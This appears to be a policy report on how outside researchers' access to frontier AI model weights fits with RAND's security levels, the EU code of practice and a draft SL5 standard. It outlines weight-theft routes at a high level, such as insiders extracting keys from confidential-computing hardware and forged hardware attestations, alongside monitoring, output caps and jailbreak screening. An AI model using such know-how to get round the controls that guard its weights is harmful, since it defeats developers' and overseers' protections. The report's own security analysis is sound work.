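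An encrypted copy of the weights in confidential-computing hardware is compatible with SL2 if the hardware runs only certified functions. OC2 attackers have little chance of getting into the server room, and the hardware should stop most of those who break in over the network. At SL3, the copy becomes the easiest way to steal the weights if the host's staff can open the server, because an insider with a $1,000 device could extract the keys. The developer can reasonably still claim SL3 if it controls the server cage and sends keys only to listed processors.

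At SL4, the copy then becomes the least protected route to the weights. RAND requires protection against physical attacks at that level, and the chipmakers say they don't provide it. State operations also have the time and staff to get into a university building, where the developer can't control the corridors, the cleaners or the other tenants. A developer aiming for SL4 would need hardware that stays secure even against the institution hosting it, which is close to the sealed device that RAND reserves for SL5.

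## What room present and planned security leaves for each kind of access

A research arrangement can only lower a security level that the developer has already reached, so a developer still working toward SL3 can't lose SL4 by letting outsiders into an isolated room. The answer to the laboratory's request therefore depends partly on how secure the leading developers are now, and they reveal little about that.

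### What developers claim about their security

The standard that Anthropic adopted in 2025 did not cover threats from sophisticated insiders. RAND's SL3 requires protection against insiders, so a developer that met only Anthropic's standard would fall somewhat short of SL3.

Anthropic has since judged its own security too weak for its next model. It delayed pretraining, the main stage of training, by at least six weeks, primarily to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the delay in a November 2026 essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He wrote that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" and that no incident had prompted the delay. A costly delay is better evidence of concern than a promise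 would be. But Amodei names no security level or class of attacker in the quoted passage, so Anthropic could have been moving from SL2 to SL3 or from SL3 to SL4.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale directly. It recommended protection roughly in line with SL2 for models that could help someone cause mass casualties, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. These recommendations were for future models and did not describe the protection Google already had. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a European code that requires them to define which attackers they defend against.

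Developers seem to be putting more resources into security. Fortune (2026) reported in September that one AI company had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April, and had blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. With a default like that, somebody has to approve a connection for outside researchers as an exception.

Independent estimates are rare. In a May talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that the most advanced might be starting on SL4, and that some were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which works closely with the companies but also has a reason to stress how far their security falls short. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practices don't reach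 SL5. A fair guess for late 2026 is that the leading developers are near SL3, have some SL4 measures in place and are far from SL5.

A developer that hasn't finished SL3 may have less to offer the laboratory than one that has. SL3 requires a developer to build certified functions, a server with capped output or an isolated room for its own staff. At a developer without any of these, researchers probably use ordinary tools that give full access to the weights. Thiergart said that some weights were still on researchers' laptops. The developer would have to build a safe interface specially for the laboratory or let the laboratory use the unsafe tools.

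### Evaluators who work like employees

On-site access may soon grow. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with "employee-like access", and proposes legislation that would include them. A White House accord has encouraged similar steps across the industry. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for evaluators to have sufficient access and for developers to guard against insider threats.

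The two aims can conflict. Employee-like access needn't include access to activations or weights, since many employees don't have it. If it does include lasting access to systems that process the weights, an embedded evaluator counts as a sophisticated insider, a type of threat that Anthropic's 2025 standard did not aim to protect against.

### The European code requires both access and security

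The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. According to the European Commission, a company may choose to sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), and the EU's AI Office chairs a task force of signatories. One of the code's three chapters, on safety and security, covers both the protection of weights and the access of outside evaluators.

Each signatory has to set a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers it intends to stop, "including non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The code defines a non-state external threat as an operation comparable to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million, with major infrastructure but no existing access to the target. This is almost the same as RAND's definition of a crime syndicate in OC3, except that RAND gives the budget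 in dollars. OC3 also covers insiders, so the minimum goal is close to SL3, although the code doesn't use RAND's levels. A signatory has to aim higher only if it expects stronger attackers, such as states.

Under the same code, evaluation teams get "adequate access to the model". That includes, "as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits", along with the model's chain of thought and the version with the fewest safety measures. The phrase "as appropriate" leaves room for a developer to refuse access to activations. Qualified outside evaluators have to take part unless the developer can't find any or the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that these evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols.

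One sentence connects the two duties by requiring a developer, when deciding how much heightened access is adequate, to "take into account the potential risks to model security" and "implement appropriate security measures for the evaluations". The second half implies that evaluations go ahead with protection, so the more natural reading is that security should determine how access is given. For example, a developer could offer a capped server instead of a copy of the weights, and refuse only if no available measure would make the access safe enough. A developer might still cite the first half to refuse access to activations.

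The AI Office can check how a developer has reconciled outside access with security. Each signatory to the code sends it a single report that describes both the access outside evaluators received and the security goal, along with the measures that meet that goal. The signatory also has to state how far those measures align with relevant guidance, and the code gives RAND's study as an example.

Under the code, appropriate access may be "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative", and Charnock and colleagues believe these correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3. They suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a significant jump in capability and AL3 for a step change. The code also allows security to rise in stages with a model's capabilities, so a model that is a step change would need both the deepest outside scrutiny and the strongest protection.

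At SL3, a developer can provide both grey-box and white-box access, because RAND allows several interfaces for studying a model's internals. The conflict between security and access becomes serious when the developer expects state attackers and has to aim for SL4. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes outsiders' grey-box and white-box access as "currently highly limited", so developers probably give less access than their present security levels permit.

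After releasing a model, signatories also have to give an adequate number of evaluators free access to its most capable version on the market, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safety measures. They can do this through an API, on their own premises, on hardware they provide, or by publishing the weights. An ordinary private copy at a university isn't on that list, though a machine that the developer supplies and controls would fit.

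The security commitment also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. Once an open model overtakes a developer's older model, the developer could give universities copies of the older one without breaking this commitment. Those copies could help researchers, since much interpretability research doesn't need the newest model, though the developer might still refuse for commercial reasons.

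### Whom RAND's SL4 ban covers

RAND's SL4 benchmark requires developers to have a rule that third parties are "never allowed access to weights or the protected setup". The protected setup is the physically separate system that holds the weights. This rule could bar every outside researcher, or only people the developer hasn't approved.

The context gives some support to the narrower reading. The same item includes instructions for employees on reporting suspected illegitimate access, if necessary to the FBI, so RAND may mainly have had intruders in mind. RAND also thinks a specialized cloud provider might be able to host weights at SL4, and expects an external team to test the physical security of the setup. Both would be impossible if no outsider could ever go near the weights or the setup.

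The wording of the SL4 rule supports the broader reading, because "never" makes no exception for approved parties. RAND does write such exceptions elsewhere. At SL3, for example, a supplier that could access sensitive materials, including weights, must show security comparable to the developer's. The SL4 rule therefore probably bars approved researchers from the weights and the protected setup. The cloud provider and the testers look like exceptions that RAND didn't state.

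Outside researchers can still use the model under SL4. Like customers, they are third parties who can send requests for answers and, if necessary, fine-tuning through a simple hardware interface. They can't enter the protected setup or run arbitrary code there.

How much this restricts a visitor depends on where the developer draws the boundary of the protected setup. RAND says the setup can be anything from a single device to a whole data center, and the same rules apply to every connection that crosses its boundary. A visiting researcher can work elsewhere in the building if the setup is one locked cage, but has to stay outside if it is the whole data center.

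Embedded evaluators might get around the ban by effectively becoming employees. For staff with direct access to weights, RAND recommends a program comparable to the one the US government uses for people who handle nuclear weapons. An evaluator who had gone through it would pose about the same risk of theft as a trusted employee. But evaluators would lose some independence, since the developer would decide who was reliable enough to evaluate it.

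### How SL4 slows research

RAND tentatively limits outgoing data at SL4 to 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. This limit covers every network connection out of the protected setup, so answers sent to customers count toward the same total.

For a 1 TB model, the limit is 50 GB a year. If the developer reserved 1 percent of that for outside research, all researchers would share 500 MB a year. They could use it to take out about 31,000 probes of 16 KB each, or the activations from every layer of a model shaped like Llama 3 70B for only about 380 tokens.

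RAND allows more than one protected setup, so the developer could create one for research with its own 50 GB, enough for about 38,000 tokens. The developer would then have another copy of the weights to guard, and a thief could combine what leaked from both setups.

SL4 also slows changes to the software that connects people to the weights. For example, RAND wants at least 24 hours between proposing a change and approving it, so that several people can see it and block it if it looks malicious. Researchers who use existing functions wouldn't notice the rule, but those who need a new function would wait at least a day for each revision.

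The European code considers 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, which allows about 20 revisions if each requires a day's wait. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, enough for perhaps four revisions. Evaluators with deeper access at SL4 would therefore need more time, or they would spend most of the evaluation waiting.

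The choice of hardware also affects how easily a developer can add a function for researchers. RAND suggests programmable chips for the interface, or fixed-function chips if the interface is especially stable. The developer can reprogram a programmable chip to add the function, but would have to replace a fixed-function one.

Monitoring would also slow research down. At SL4, every communication has to match one of a small set of well-understood behaviors, and anything else raises an alert that someone has to investigate. Interpretability researchers often try new kinds of experiment, so they would set off many alerts early in a project. A developer could avoid some of these alerts by agreeing with them in advance on the types of experiment.

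### Two versions of SL5

RAND offers two ways to store weights at SL5. One is a completely isolated network, which it expects to host training and at least the research that needs direct access to the weights, including some interpretability work. RAND expects public services to use the other, a sealed device that runs a model without releasing its weights.

RAND approves outside connections to the isolated network only if they are critical to production. Anyone without such a connection has to work on site. Even authorized staff may use the system only with another trusted and authorized person present, and guards are armed. A researcher could still query the model from a university through a sealed device, but could not read its activations from there.

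The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues rules out even the queries, because it prohibits all external connections to the SL5 network. It is meant mainly for a company whose best model does AI research internally and that gets little of its value from customers. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could continue to run its models for users at SL5. The draft's ban applies only to "covered models", those above a capability threshold that the developer sets, so weaker models could stay available through an ordinary API.

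The draft divides the isolated network into two parts. The weight enclaves hold the covered models and run only tested and signed code. The draft also bans interactive coding there, so a researcher couldn't run a few lines, look at the result and then write the next few. On the wider network, the draft permits quick experiments with code that hasn't had a full human review, in confined environments without direct access to the covered models' weights.

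Outside researchers could follow the same path as staff. They would develop a method on a weaker model and submit the finished program, which would run inside an enclave after being tested and signed. The draft sets no time for the approval. It also lists as an open question whether the hardware can verify interpretability workloads well enough to prevent individually harmless operations from being combined to steal the weights.

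Developers have to hold all external data entering the network in a separate staging area and screen it for content that could compromise a model, including jailbreak attempts. The rule explicitly covers prompts and evaluation data. The screening should catch an evaluator's collection of jailbreaks, so a person would have to review and release it. This review would delay the evaluator and let the developer see the tests.

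The bandwidth limit applies to data leaving the enclave. To save bandwidth, the draft suggests, among other things, stripping the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave. Evaluators who rely on the chain of thought, which is part of AL1, would then have to analyze it inside the enclave.

The draft would permit supervised visits. People with the highest of its five staff clearances must work in pairs in the protected areas, while everyone else, including vendors, must have a constant escort and a record kept of all their activities. The draft also bans wireless devices. However, RAND's SL5 includes all the SL4 rules and so keeps the ban on third parties.

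Remote offices can also join the network if they meet the same physical standards and use two encryption devices from different suppliers. The draft describes the developer's own sites, but a government institute could conceivably build such an office. Its researchers could then query a covered model without traveling.

This table combines RAND's benchmarks with the draft. The forms of access and the delays are inferences, because neither document was written for outside researchers.

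| Access | What could survive at SL4 | What could survive at SL5 | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| API queries | Queries through the hardware interface, within the shared output limit | Queries to sealed devices under RAND's version; queries from inside the isolated network under the draft | Little at SL4; screening of prompts under the draft |
| API fine-tuning | A fixed recipe, if the developer considers it necessary | Restricted tuning on a sealed device, or signed code in an enclave | Little for an existing recipe; at least a day for a changed interface at SL4 |
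| Remote internals | Perhaps reviewed programs that return short results | No remote connection from outside; staff could run an outsider's signed program | At least a day per revision at SL4; testing and signing at SL5 |
| On-site work | Work outside the protected setup | Escorted work under the draft; none near the weights on a strict reading of RAND | Screening before the visit, then the same review of code |
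| Transferred copy | None | A sealed device, or an enclave at the other institution | Years, since the hardware or the building has to come first |

### Whether high security ends outside access

There is a good case that these requirements would end outside access. SL4 bars third parties from the protected setup, and the draft cuts off the outside world entirely. Vetting outside researchers would also be difficult. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" even for a developer's own staff and think governments may have to help. In 2025, Thiergart considered US security clearances too slow for the AI industry. An evaluator with a four-week project is unlikely to get through a process that developers already find too slow for employees.

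Visitors would also take up scarce staff time. The draft requires each one to have an escort with the highest clearance, and the developer would rather have those employees working on its models. A company in a close race with competitors could easily decide that outside research wasn't worth the trouble.

The opposite argument is that the strictest security rules also restrict employees, so outsiders can work under the same rules. At SL2, staff may work with the weights directly, so an outsider with staff-like access gets a great deal. At SL5, even the developer's own researchers can't run unsigned code or be alone with the system. A program from an outside laboratory can go through the same tests, run on the same hardware and face the same output limit as one from an employee. The developer has to build these controls anyway, because an OC5 attacker has a better than 80 percent chance of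 placing a recruit among the staff. Hurel and colleagues recommend that security concerns shouldn't impede safety-critical evaluation, and shared interfaces of this kind are the most plausible way to follow that advice at high security levels.

The second case is stronger for programs, and the first for people, because reviewers can examine a program before it runs but can't judge a visitor's loyalties with the same confidence. Outsiders could therefore keep a good deal of influence over which experiments are run while losing most of their opportunity to run them. This would hinder exploratory interpretability most, while standard evaluations and well-understood probes could continue fairly well.

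An outside evaluator who hands over a program also has to trust the developer to run it on the right model and return the real results. The draft requires AI chips to prove to remote parties which firmware they are running, and a similar proof could cover the evaluator's program and the model. But the TEE.fail attack showed that someone with physical access to current hardware can forge such proofs, and the developer has that access. Until the hardware improves, a cleared or escorted observer on site may be a more reliable check.

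The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be ready for SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and able to move to it within six months of deciding to. Moving to SL5 in the middle of a research project could end a remote connection that had been acceptable at SL3. Outside laboratories that expect to keep studying the most capable models would benefit from turning their established methods into fixed, reviewable programs before the move, and developers could agree in advance on how outsiders will submit those programs.
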